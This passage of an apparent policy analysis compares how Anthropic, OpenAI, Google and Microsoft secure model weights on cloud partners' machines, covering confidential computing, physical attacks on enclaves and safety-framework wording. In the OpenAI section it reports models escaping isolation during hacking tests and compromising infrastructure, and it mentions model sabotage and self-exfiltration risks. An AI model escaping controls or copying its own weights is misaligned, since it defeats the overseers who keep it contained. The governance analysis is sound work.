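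The developer also has to trust the company that vouches for the hardware. For Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips, that is the chipmaker, which is usually not the host. Amazon both designs Nitro and runs the data centres, so a developer who checks a Nitro attestation is still relying on Amazon.

### What Anthropic's paper shows about current data centres

Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask hosts to isolate the enclave in hardware and to guarantee that nobody can forge its attestations. They also suggest, as an option, that hosts restrict their staff's access, including access to the administrative controls that can copy or reconfigure a service. The design assumes that an attacker may control every machine and network outside the enclave, and that the developer, the host and the user do not trust one another.

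Habryka based his inference about Anthropic's hosts on the paper's framing and timing, and on his belief that most of these measures were not standard practice. But the paper describes a general design and was not based on an audit of any data centre. It notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had confidential-computing products that provide "some of the guarantees" it describes. Irregular called the technology an "emerging" way to secure weights when it announced the paper, which suggests that its use was not yet routine in mid-2025.

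The paper also doesn't offer a full defence against people with physical access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks that their design inherits from the hardware. For such risks, they generally advise watching for newly disclosed flaws and installing patches promptly. A data centre could therefore follow the paper closely and still lose the weights to someone who opens a server. This makes the paper poor evidence that Anthropic was breaking its policy, but it supports Habryka's underlying worry about physical access.

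The design also protects weights only while a model is answering requests, not while it is being trained on a rented cloud. According to the paper, an insecure backup could defeat the design.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for handing weights to someone else's machines. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the manifest is a signed file that ties a specific set of weights to the conditions for unlocking them. These conditions include the fingerprints of approved software and the evidence that the hardware must supply. The developer signs the file, as does a custodian who runs the key server. If the host is also the custodian, the developer must still trust the host with the key.

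The standard adds a way to withdraw access later. The enclave must renew its permission at set intervals, and if it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. A developer could use this to shut down a partner's copy without entering the partner's accounts, provided the software works as intended and nobody has already extracted the weights.

The public demonstration does not test any of this on protected hardware. It runs the key server and the model's software as one ordinary program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). In a trial described by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the program released the key for an approved fingerprint and withheld it for an altered one. The standard's 91 public tests also passed, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic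 check of the AI chip.

OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That would be better evidence that the standard works on real machines, but the account is the company's own. Pogorelec also points out that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the hardware.

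### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reported that the team extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, along with attestation keys that an attacker could use to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The equipment was cheap, according to SC Media.

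*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another physical attack, which interferes with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD hardware. On Intel hardware, the attack can also forge attestations. Forged attestations are especially serious for model weights because a key server that accepts one may release the key to a machine the thief controls, even if the developer controls the server.

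AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks. SC Media reported that Intel doesn't plan one either. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a similar attack from 2025 to the way current processors encrypt memory, and concludes that fixing this requires hardware changes. It adds that closely guarded data centres are more resistant because an attacker has to reach the machine. Such guarding helps against outsiders, but the host's own staff may already be inside the data centre.

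*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that the design treats the company running the hypervisor as untrusted but assumes that the company housing the server will not attack it physically. In most clouds, these are the same company. The design therefore assumes that neither a technician working on a running server nor a team sent by an executive will attack the chip. To protect against them, the developer has to rely on the host's guards, cameras and logs.

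Some attacks don't require physical access. *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe how highly privileged software can extract data from AMD's protected virtual machines. The host's administrators, whom this technology is supposed to keep out, have such privileges on an ordinary cloud server.

### What protects frontier models now

Amazon has built all its modern rented servers on Nitro. Wilson lists attestation for these servers as a 2025 addition and says AI models must run without exposing their weights to operators, but does not say whether Amazon uses attestation for Claude.

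Elsewhere, companies use confidential computing largely to protect users' data. Meta does this for WhatsApp, and its system was among those affected by the diversion flaw that Sardar's team found. Google Cloud offers developers tools that keep a user's prompt encrypted until it reaches an enclave. An enclave used for privacy can also protect weights, but only if the weights arrive encrypted and the host cannot get the key.

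Cohere, which develops its own language models, offers a service that comes closer to what a frontier developer would need. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Model Vault Encrypted runs models in virtual machines whose memory the cloud operator cannot read, and an Intel service checks the attestation. This should also protect the weights while they are in that memory.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts that enclaves will eventually become the default for the most capable models, and argues that the developers of those models have good reason to encrypt their weights this way. Some developers may already do so without announcing it. Anthropic has declined to discuss its arrangements with particular partners, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of its cloud hosts decrypts Claude only inside an enclave, or who holds the key.

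## Anthropic's 2026 policy and its California compliance framework

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that Habryka and Karnofsky had argued over. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic has revised it four times since, most recently on 8 July. The July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no clause on third-party environments. Version 2.2 had required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 Security Standard on a partner's machines. The policy no longer sets out that standard's criteria for partners or for Anthropic itself, and it no longer requires Anthropic to regularly review its vendors' and suppliers' security.

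The change affects copies that partners already had. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), version 3 applies to every model the report covers, regardless of which version was in force when Anthropic first deployed it.

### What Anthropic promises and what it only recommends

Under the earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It gave up that approach because it now thinks that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

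Three of the policy's four capability thresholds deal with theft of the weights.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
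| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4, so that even well-resourced groups are unlikely to succeed |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central monitoring of AI development | Roughly SL4, with teams backed by leading states and the most privileged insiders also in scope |

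In setting out Anthropic's own plan, the policy links "ASL-3 protections" to the May 2025 announcement, and Anthropic promises to keep its measures equally or more robust over time. The activation report released with that announcement stated that partners must implement equivalent security controls, so the duty arguably survives. But the policy's summary of the protections doesn't mention partners, and Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics. Because the duty would survive only through a link, Anthropic could drop it much more easily than a numbered criterion in the policy.

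The recommendations are stricter. SL4 would rule out much of the way Anthropic serves Claude today, because RAND's list for that level gives third parties no access to the weights. In the last row, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to stop the strongest plausible attackers that are not under a credible industry-wide safety regime. This condition directly affects Anthropic's hosts, because companies under such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

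A regime of this kind would presumably cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build their own models. A developer could then leave its weights with them without having to guard against their executives. Until such a regime exists, the recommendation seems to count the three hosts among the attackers a developer should stop, but only if an attack by them is plausible, which Karnofsky doubted. This may soon matter in practice, because Anthropic thinks its systems could reach this threshold as early as 2027.

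### "Insider" still has no definition

Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Version 3.4 uses "insider" without defining it. Anthropic plans to monitor its development work for concerning behaviour by insiders, who now include AI systems as well as people. For the most capable models, it recommends protection against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", with controls on contractors and employees, including its chief executive. These people all work for the developer. A host's technician might be one of the "other insiders", but nothing in the policy confirms it.

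The exclusion from footnote 11 has moved to the Risk Reports, which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. In the February report, Anthropic again leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope and still defines them as insiders with access to systems that process the weights. It does not use Karnofsky's narrower test, which requires authorised access to the weights themselves. A technician with access to the machines therefore still counts as a sophisticated insider, if a partner's staff count as insiders at all.

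Anthropic also kept corporate espionage in scope and still excludes about ten groups with state-level resources. It is still unclear whether that exclusion covers the hosts. A change in wording slightly weakens Habryka's reading. The 2025 footnote explained the phrase "internal employees", but the report's appendix on weight security refers to "unsophisticated insiders", which could more easily include a partner's staff.

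Anthropic's reason for the exclusion has changed more than the wording has. In 2025 it argued that the dangers it had in mind at ASL-3 did not warrant protection against these insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Its second report, published in August, went further. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, says Anthropic acknowledged there that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The exclusion now seems to reflect the limits of what Anthropic can prevent, so outsiders have less reason to infer from it that theft by such people would be harmless.

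### How Anthropic's weight controls would work at a host

The February report lists ten notable controls on the weights, several of which fit systems that Anthropic runs itself. For example, only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to systems containing the weights, and a second employee must approve each access request. Amazon runs the Bedrock copy of Claude, so any staff who operate that copy presumably work under Amazon's versions of these rules. Anthropic does not say in the appendix what those versions must include.

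Other controls depend on the host's cooperation. Anthropic uses the cloud's policy tools to stop anyone from writing the weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a hacker who steals a login can't perform them from elsewhere. Neither measure offers much protection against the cloud company itself, which operates the tools and the network.

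Anthropic sorts possible attacks into six categories. The two most relevant to a host are physical attacks and compromise of cloud infrastructure, but the appendix gives no partner duties for either and omits the 2025 line about equivalent controls. Under the new policy, when Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises to keep its practice in line with the description or to report noteworthy departures. If it never describes a safeguard, readers have nothing to compare with its later practice.

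According to ai.rud.is, the August report also lists ten controls, and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. Some of the caveats may concern partners. Keeping weaknesses from attackers is a reasonable motive for the redactions, but with them in place, outsiders cannot tell how far the controls extend.

### Anthropic's hosts in 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft remain Claude's main cloud hosts. The February report lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure among the services that offer Claude Opus 4.6, alongside Anthropic's own. Channel Insider's *Anthropic's AI Push Signals Major Shift for Channel Partners* describes Claude as running on all three clouds, using Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as Nvidia's. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, is available only to people with security clearances. Amazon hosts it in its Secret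 and Top Secret clouds, so at least some of Claude's weights are in the kind of high-security cloud that Habryka contrasted with ordinary data centres.

All three hosts compete with Anthropic, Google most directly, through its Gemini models. They have also invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, which gives them some financial reason to protect it.

In the August report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warned that weight theft would become harder to prevent as new computing capacity came online at providers whose security varied in maturity. It also expected thieves to become more interested in stealing weights, because its other defences make it harder to copy a model's abilities through use that looks legitimate. When providers differ, a rule that every copy must meet the same criteria matters most at the one with the weakest security. Anthropic removed that rule from its policy six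 months before it published the warning.

### What the Roadmap adds

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it grades its own progress but which it does not treat as hard commitments. Version 2.2 of its policy required Anthropic to show that it was highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights. The Roadmap keeps this as a goal, but in it Anthropic says only that it hopes and expects its measures will remain sufficient, and that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

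Anthropic's main security goal, due by 1 July 2027, is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements to its internal systems. On 19 October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to this goal. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and deploys more on bare metal (servers without the cloud provider's usual software layer). Guards and cameras at Anthropic's own sites would not protect the copy of the weights in Amazon's data centres. They could reduce the risk from third-party hosts only if Anthropic moved work from the cloud to its own sites.

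Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the Roadmap, shows that a study more directly relevant to hosts was a candidate for ambitious security research in February 2026. It would have examined whether the company could use confidential computing throughout the development of its models, but Anthropic chose two other projects.

- Anthropic built prototypes of a research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks. By October it had mostly measured how much this would slow its researchers down, and it had not focused on the physical controls that such an environment would need.
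- It built a system that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could expose someone who altered or replaced the weights, but a thief who copies them leaves the outputs unchanged.

Anthropic may use confidential computing outside these projects. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it has not said whose machines it will use.

### What outside reviewers examined

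Outside review of the Risk Reports has so far dealt mainly with dangers other than weight theft. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but Anthropic covers weight theft in the section on chemical and biological weapons and in an appendix. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on nonpublic evidence, so Anthropic is willing to show an outsider material that it withholds from the public. A similar review of Anthropic's weight security could examine its arrangements with hosts without publishing them.

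An earlier METR review gives some idea of what such a reviewer can add. METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had attributed one to public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" was a more appropriate label.

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to obtain an external review only if a report covers models that have reached the automated-research threshold and contains significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the Trust did not request a review of the August report and urges it to do so next time. Mowshowitz is also not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights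 out of the company's systems. His criticism leaves open whether a host could take the weights.

The reports have nevertheless revealed some security failures at outside companies. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of the incident about four months later, from the August report.

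### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

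This wording covers a cloud host's technicians and executives whether they count as internal or external. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. It requires developers to describe their approach, and it does not specify that the description must cover other companies' machines. A developer could describe its own systems in detail and its partners' only briefly.

The word "unreleased" is less clear. The August report discusses an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic does not plan to release it, so its weights are plainly unreleased. Customers can use other Claude models, but Anthropic has never published their weights, so the more natural reading is that the clause covers them too. On a narrower reading, the clause would protect models in training or internal use but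 not the copies that Amazon serves to customers.

If a developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Developers also do not have to report every theft to the state, because SB 53 treats theft of the weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In its June 2026 policy proposal, *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommended a broader definition that includes any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights. This definition would cover a theft from a host even if nobody had yet misused the copy.

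New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law and also places its duties on developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance framework, which covers the protection of model weights, in December 2025. The framework is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic says it uses other documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy or differ from it. Violating the policy therefore does not automatically violate SB 53. A partner's poor security would breach the compliance framework only if Anthropic had made a commitment in it that covers the partner's copy of the weights.

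SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule covers statements outside the framework too, so Anthropic could face a penalty if it knowingly gave a false account of its hosts' security in a Risk Report.

### The five questions since version 2.2

Anthropic now publishes more about its own security and promises less about its partners'.

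| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4 and the Risk Reports, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes: a model in a partner's environment had to meet the security criteria | Weaker: the policy has no clause on copies held by partners |
| Standard | Largely equivalent: the same criteria applied, and the activation report required equivalent controls | Uncertain: the equivalent controls survive only if they are part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promises to maintain |
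| Proof | Weak: Anthropic had to document how partners' copies would meet the criteria, and an officer reviewed major contracts | Weaker: the officer still reviews major contracts, but the documentation duty has gone |
| Threat | Disputed for both the host's technician and its executive | Still disputed: Anthropic kept the same access test and did not define "insider" |
| Disclosure | Mostly at Anthropic's discretion | Better: regular reports must cover noteworthy changes in safeguards and disclose that redactions exist, but Anthropic may still choose whether to announce a serious breach of its policy |

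## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its cloud partners

OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework in December 2023. The newest version appears to be the second, the *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025. Its list of security requirements does not name any cloud host or serving partner, so any duty to protect the weights on those companies' machines would have to come from a general clause about suppliers.

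### Which version is in force

OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review does not have to produce a new version. In summer 2026 the company decided it needed a new version. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

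OpenAI announced a broader approach that would build on and go beyond its current framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was already under way.

Version 2 still seemed to apply in mid-November. With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card, which is a report on what the model can do and how the company has made it safe. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers the same three areas as Version 2 (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) and uses the same two danger levels, High and Critical.

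In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that the law does not require.

### What OpenAI requires for High models

A model reaches High if, for example, it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, or if it can carry out cyberattacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires the security controls listed in an appendix, starting during development, when the weights may exist only on the machines used for training. OpenAI calls the appendix as a whole illustrative but introduces the security list as practices it "will require".

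The list now applies to much of what OpenAI sells. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including the smallest. Four of the listed controls bear on partners:

- layered defences, including data-centre security, isolation of workloads and encryption
- strictly limited access to models, with multi-factor authentication and sometimes additional approvals
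- hardware and software from reputable sources, with "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers and software libraries"
- regular checks by independent auditors, whose findings OpenAI summarises publicly.

Any duty on partners would have to come from the supplier clause. A cloud host is a third-party supplier in the ordinary sense, but the clause appears under the heading of software supply chains, so OpenAI may have been thinking mainly of companies whose products it installs. The requirement for data-centre security supports the broader reading, which includes cloud hosts, since it would achieve little if it excluded rented data centres.

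Even on that reading, the duty to vet is weak, because OpenAI could vet a host, find its security somewhat worse than OpenAI's own, and still comply. RAND's SL3, by contrast, requires any supplier that could access the weights to have security commensurate with the developer's.

Equivalent protection is also hard to define here. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed the attackers it promised to stop, whereas OpenAI refers only to "external and internal adversaries". A partner can't show that it stops the same attackers without knowing which ones OpenAI means to stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects more generally that readers cannot judge the level of security from principles like these.

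Elsewhere in the appendix, OpenAI does mention giving weights to others, as part of a possible safeguard against misuse. It might vary the conditions of access, including "releasing weights", according to how much it trusts the recipient. This could cover a partner with its own copy. But that trust depends on whether the recipient would use the model harmfully, and a well-meaning partner can still have poor security.

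### Astra and the missing Critical standard

Version 2 of the framework sets no security standard for Critical models. OpenAI promised instead to halt development of any such model until it had specified a standard.

That promise became relevant with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level and could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused some work on Astra, continued the rest under stricter controls, and began releasing the model on 3 September.

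The controls announced in August included isolated test environments, restricted network access and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company uses encryption and tighter access controls to protect Astra's checkpoints, the saved versions of its weights. Both passages are about OpenAI's internal work and leave open whether a partner that serves Astra to customers must protect its copy in the same way.

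In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI considers two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. A thief using stolen weights would fall under the first, but OpenAI's monitoring and account restrictions would not apply to the stolen copy. The copy would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, although the thief could try to retrain it to remove those refusals. Securing every copy therefore matters more for Astra than for a model that needs fewer safeguards.

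### Who holds OpenAI's weights

Among OpenAI's cloud partners, Microsoft has the best-documented claim to a copy of the model weights. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032, and that Microsoft retains rights to model weights. The announcement set no security standard for those weights. Microsoft has also stated in its Azure OpenAI documentation that it hosts the models in Azure, separately from the services OpenAI operates.

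When Astra came out, *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026) announced that Microsoft Foundry would offer the model, at first through a limited-access programme. Microsoft's machines probably hold Astra's weights too, but this is an inference from how Microsoft served earlier models.

Amazon's Bedrock began offering OpenAI's proprietary models in 2026, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, lists AWS as one way to get it. If Amazon runs Astra on Bedrock as it runs Claude, Amazon controls a copy that OpenAI cannot reach. The announcement does not confirm that Amazon runs Astra this way, and a cloud can also sell a model that the developer operates, as Microsoft Foundry does with Claude.

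OpenAI has also announced large contracts for computing power with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, among others. Some of its weights almost certainly pass through these companies' machines. The contracts do not show which models run where, or whether the suppliers' staff could access the weights.

In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in "our external deployment". If that includes Microsoft's and Amazon's customers, either OpenAI runs the model for them or the partners have agreed to run its monitors. The second would be a flow-down and would suggest that OpenAI can get its partners to accept safety terms. But these monitors check the model's behaviour and would not detect someone copying the weights.

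### What OpenAI publishes about security at its hosts

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses this most directly. It lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logs as protections for the weights, and says that "access controls and inspections" protect the physical security of OpenAI's "hosting infrastructure". The document names no cloud host or serving partner, but "hosting infrastructure" presumably includes cloud partners' data centres, because OpenAI rents so much of its infrastructure.

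OpenAI doesn't specify who carries out the inspections, how often, or what they look for. Its statement could refer to inspections of Amazon's server halls by OpenAI's own inspectors or by Amazon itself, but only inspections by OpenAI would give it independent evidence about Amazon.

The encryption applies to weights in storage and in transit, but not while a chip is using them. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI's earlier call for research and investment, addressed this gap by asking for confidential computing on AI chips. It also asked for guaranteed isolation between a cloud's customers, better physical security in data centres, and audits designed for AI. The list in the governance framework is not exhaustive, so OpenAI may already use some of these measures at its hosts.

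OpenAI lists its protections for weights under the heading "unreleased model weights", a phrase that also appears in SB 53. The wording raises the same doubt for Astra as for Claude. But OpenAI describes its security programme as a whole as protecting "model weights", without the word "unreleased".

OpenAI's security programme is also certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside auditors test whether controls worked over a period of months. These audits may provide little evidence about a cloud host's security. Under SOC 2, a company can include its suppliers' controls in the audit, or leave them out and rely on the suppliers' own reports. OpenAI does not state in the framework which method it uses.

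In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI promised to give "recommended security controls" to the outside organisations that test its models, for use in riskier evaluations. A recommendation is weaker than Anthropic's 2025 statement that partners "must implement" equivalent controls, and this one applies to testers, who may never hold a copy of the weights.

In its October policy paper, OpenAI proposed that governments require developers, "inference providers" (companies that host and run AI models), businesses that offer AI to customers, and users to secure the systems they control. Such a law would bind a host regardless of its contract terms, but the government's standard could be lower than OpenAI's. Also, when a developer runs its model on rented machines, the developer and the host each control part of the system.

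### The five questions applied to OpenAI

OpenAI has not published the security terms of its contracts with cloud hosts. Such contracts are usually confidential, and the terms may well be strict. The Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of the fuller safety and security framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU Code, and the fuller version could also include a clause on partners. The answers below cover only OpenAI's public commitments.

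1. Scope: probably yes, but only by implication. The controls for High models apply from development onwards and include data-centre security, and the governance framework covers "hosting infrastructure". OpenAI does not state in either passage that it means other companies' machines.

2. Standard: no public requirement of equivalent protection. OpenAI promises to vet and monitor its suppliers, without specifying how good their security must be. A contract could set a much higher standard, and nobody outside could tell.

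3. Proof: some, mostly about OpenAI itself. It commits to independent audits, and to inspections of hosting infrastructure by someone it doesn't identify. It has announced no flow-down for weight security and no attestation by its hosts. This is where the lack of public detail is weakest as evidence, because companies rarely publish audit rights or technical arrangements of this kind.

4. Threat: unclear for the host's technician and weaker still for its executive. OpenAI counts employees and contractors as its personnel, screens them and watches for unusual activity. A technician employed by Microsoft or Amazon is not obviously either, though access controls at the data centre should offer some protection. An executive who ordered a theft could be in charge of those controls. The phrase "internal adversaries" could cover both people, but OpenAI does not define it.

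5. Disclosure: limited. OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its audits and to report incidents when the law requires it. It has no specific duty to announce that a partner's security has fallen short. Because the governance framework is also its SB 53 framework, California could penalise OpenAI for failing to follow it, including the sentence on hosting infrastructure. To do so, the state would first have to find out what the inspections at a host involve.

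## Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI: developers that run their own data centres

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI run large data centres, so they can keep more of their work in-house than Anthropic and OpenAI can. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also host competitors' models, and someone who wanted to steal Claude could try their data centres instead of Anthropic's offices. The relevant questions are whether each company's safety framework protects the company's own models on other companies' machines, and whether it protects other developers' models on the company's machines.

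### How Google ties security to capability

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, writes the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The current version appears to be 3.1, published on 17 April. It defines Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions, and recommends a security level for each, numbered to match RAND's.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
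|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Help enough with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want it, but automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ | The harm would be slower, and society can defend itself |
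| Substantially accelerate AI progress | 3 | A thief could use it to build stronger models, though much of the gain comes from the systems around the model |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous models |

Google devised Level 2+ and introduced it in this version. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Greenblatt's objection to Anthropic's reasoning about weapons applies to the first row too, because a capable group might steal the model for its commercial value.

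Google commits to less than its level numbers suggest. It explains in a footnote that it adopts the goals behind RAND's levels and not the specific measures, so it doesn't take on RAND's supplier rule at SL3 or the ban on third-party access at SL4. Google could claim Level 4 for a model while a partner held a copy, if it judged the copy safe from the attackers that RAND's level is meant to stop.

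Google also doesn't commit to the recommended levels. It will accept the risk from a model at one of these thresholds if the weights have the recommended security, if it "otherwise" judges their security adequate, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Matching the security that other developers apply to similar models, for example, can count as adequate. Google argues that strong security at one company achieves little when a thief can get an equally capable model elsewhere. That is true of any single theft, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

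*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes Level 2+ but criticises the framework for relying on Google's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

### Whether Google's security follows a copy to another company

The framework has no clause on copies held by other companies, and the rest of its wording leaves unclear whether they are covered. Google's test is whether it has applied adequate security to "the model weights", which could mean every copy, wherever it is. But the security measures it then describes, and the penetration tests it uses to check them, are for its own infrastructure.

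Google counts giving a model to any outside organisation as an external deployment, which requires a review beforehand. The review is about misuse, and the safeguards Google lists for it include monitoring, user verification and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but not the recipient's defences against theft. Google also treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than public ones. That makes sense for misuse, but a thief could still steal the weights from a single partner with poor security.

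Google's agreement with Apple shows how hard it can be to tell whether a partner has a copy of a model's weights. In January 2026 Google and Apple announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and its own cloud servers (Google, 2026). This suggested that weights derived from Gemini would move to Apple's machines, but in June The Next Web reported that the largest of the new models, with 1.2 trillion parameters, runs on servers in Google Cloud, while Apple's devices and servers handle simpler requests. According to press reports collected in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence.

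The biggest model therefore seems to have stayed with Google. Whether the framework would cover the smaller ones depends on how Apple and Google made them. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so a customised Gemini could still count as Gemini. But the framework covers only models whose abilities are close to or beyond those of Google's other models, which would probably exclude any model small enough to run on a phone.

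### Microsoft's framework and the models it hosts

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), last revised in February, is separate from OpenAI's document of the same title. Microsoft rates its most advanced models as low, medium, high or critical risk and applies stronger security to those with higher ratings.

Microsoft commits to protecting high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It gives examples of how it might do this, such as restricting access to the most capable models' weights mainly to core research, safety and security teams, encrypting the weights, and having experts simulate a theft. For critical-risk models, it promises its highest level of security but hasn't settled on the measures, which "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

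On paper, Microsoft's promise covers more of the company's own staff than Anthropic's does, because it does not exclude insiders who have access to the weights. But Microsoft does not define "insider", and "most" may apply to insider threats as well as to cybercrime groups. Microsoft also doesn't mention corporate espionage, which Anthropic lists among the threats it must stop.

Microsoft's framework has no rule for partners that run its models. The approach relies on Microsoft operating the infrastructure where it trains and deploys them. If another company ran a Microsoft model, that would no longer be true, and no other clause in the framework would protect that company's copy.

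Microsoft's framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning the development of Microsoft's own models. Two passages might extend it to models that Microsoft hosts for others.

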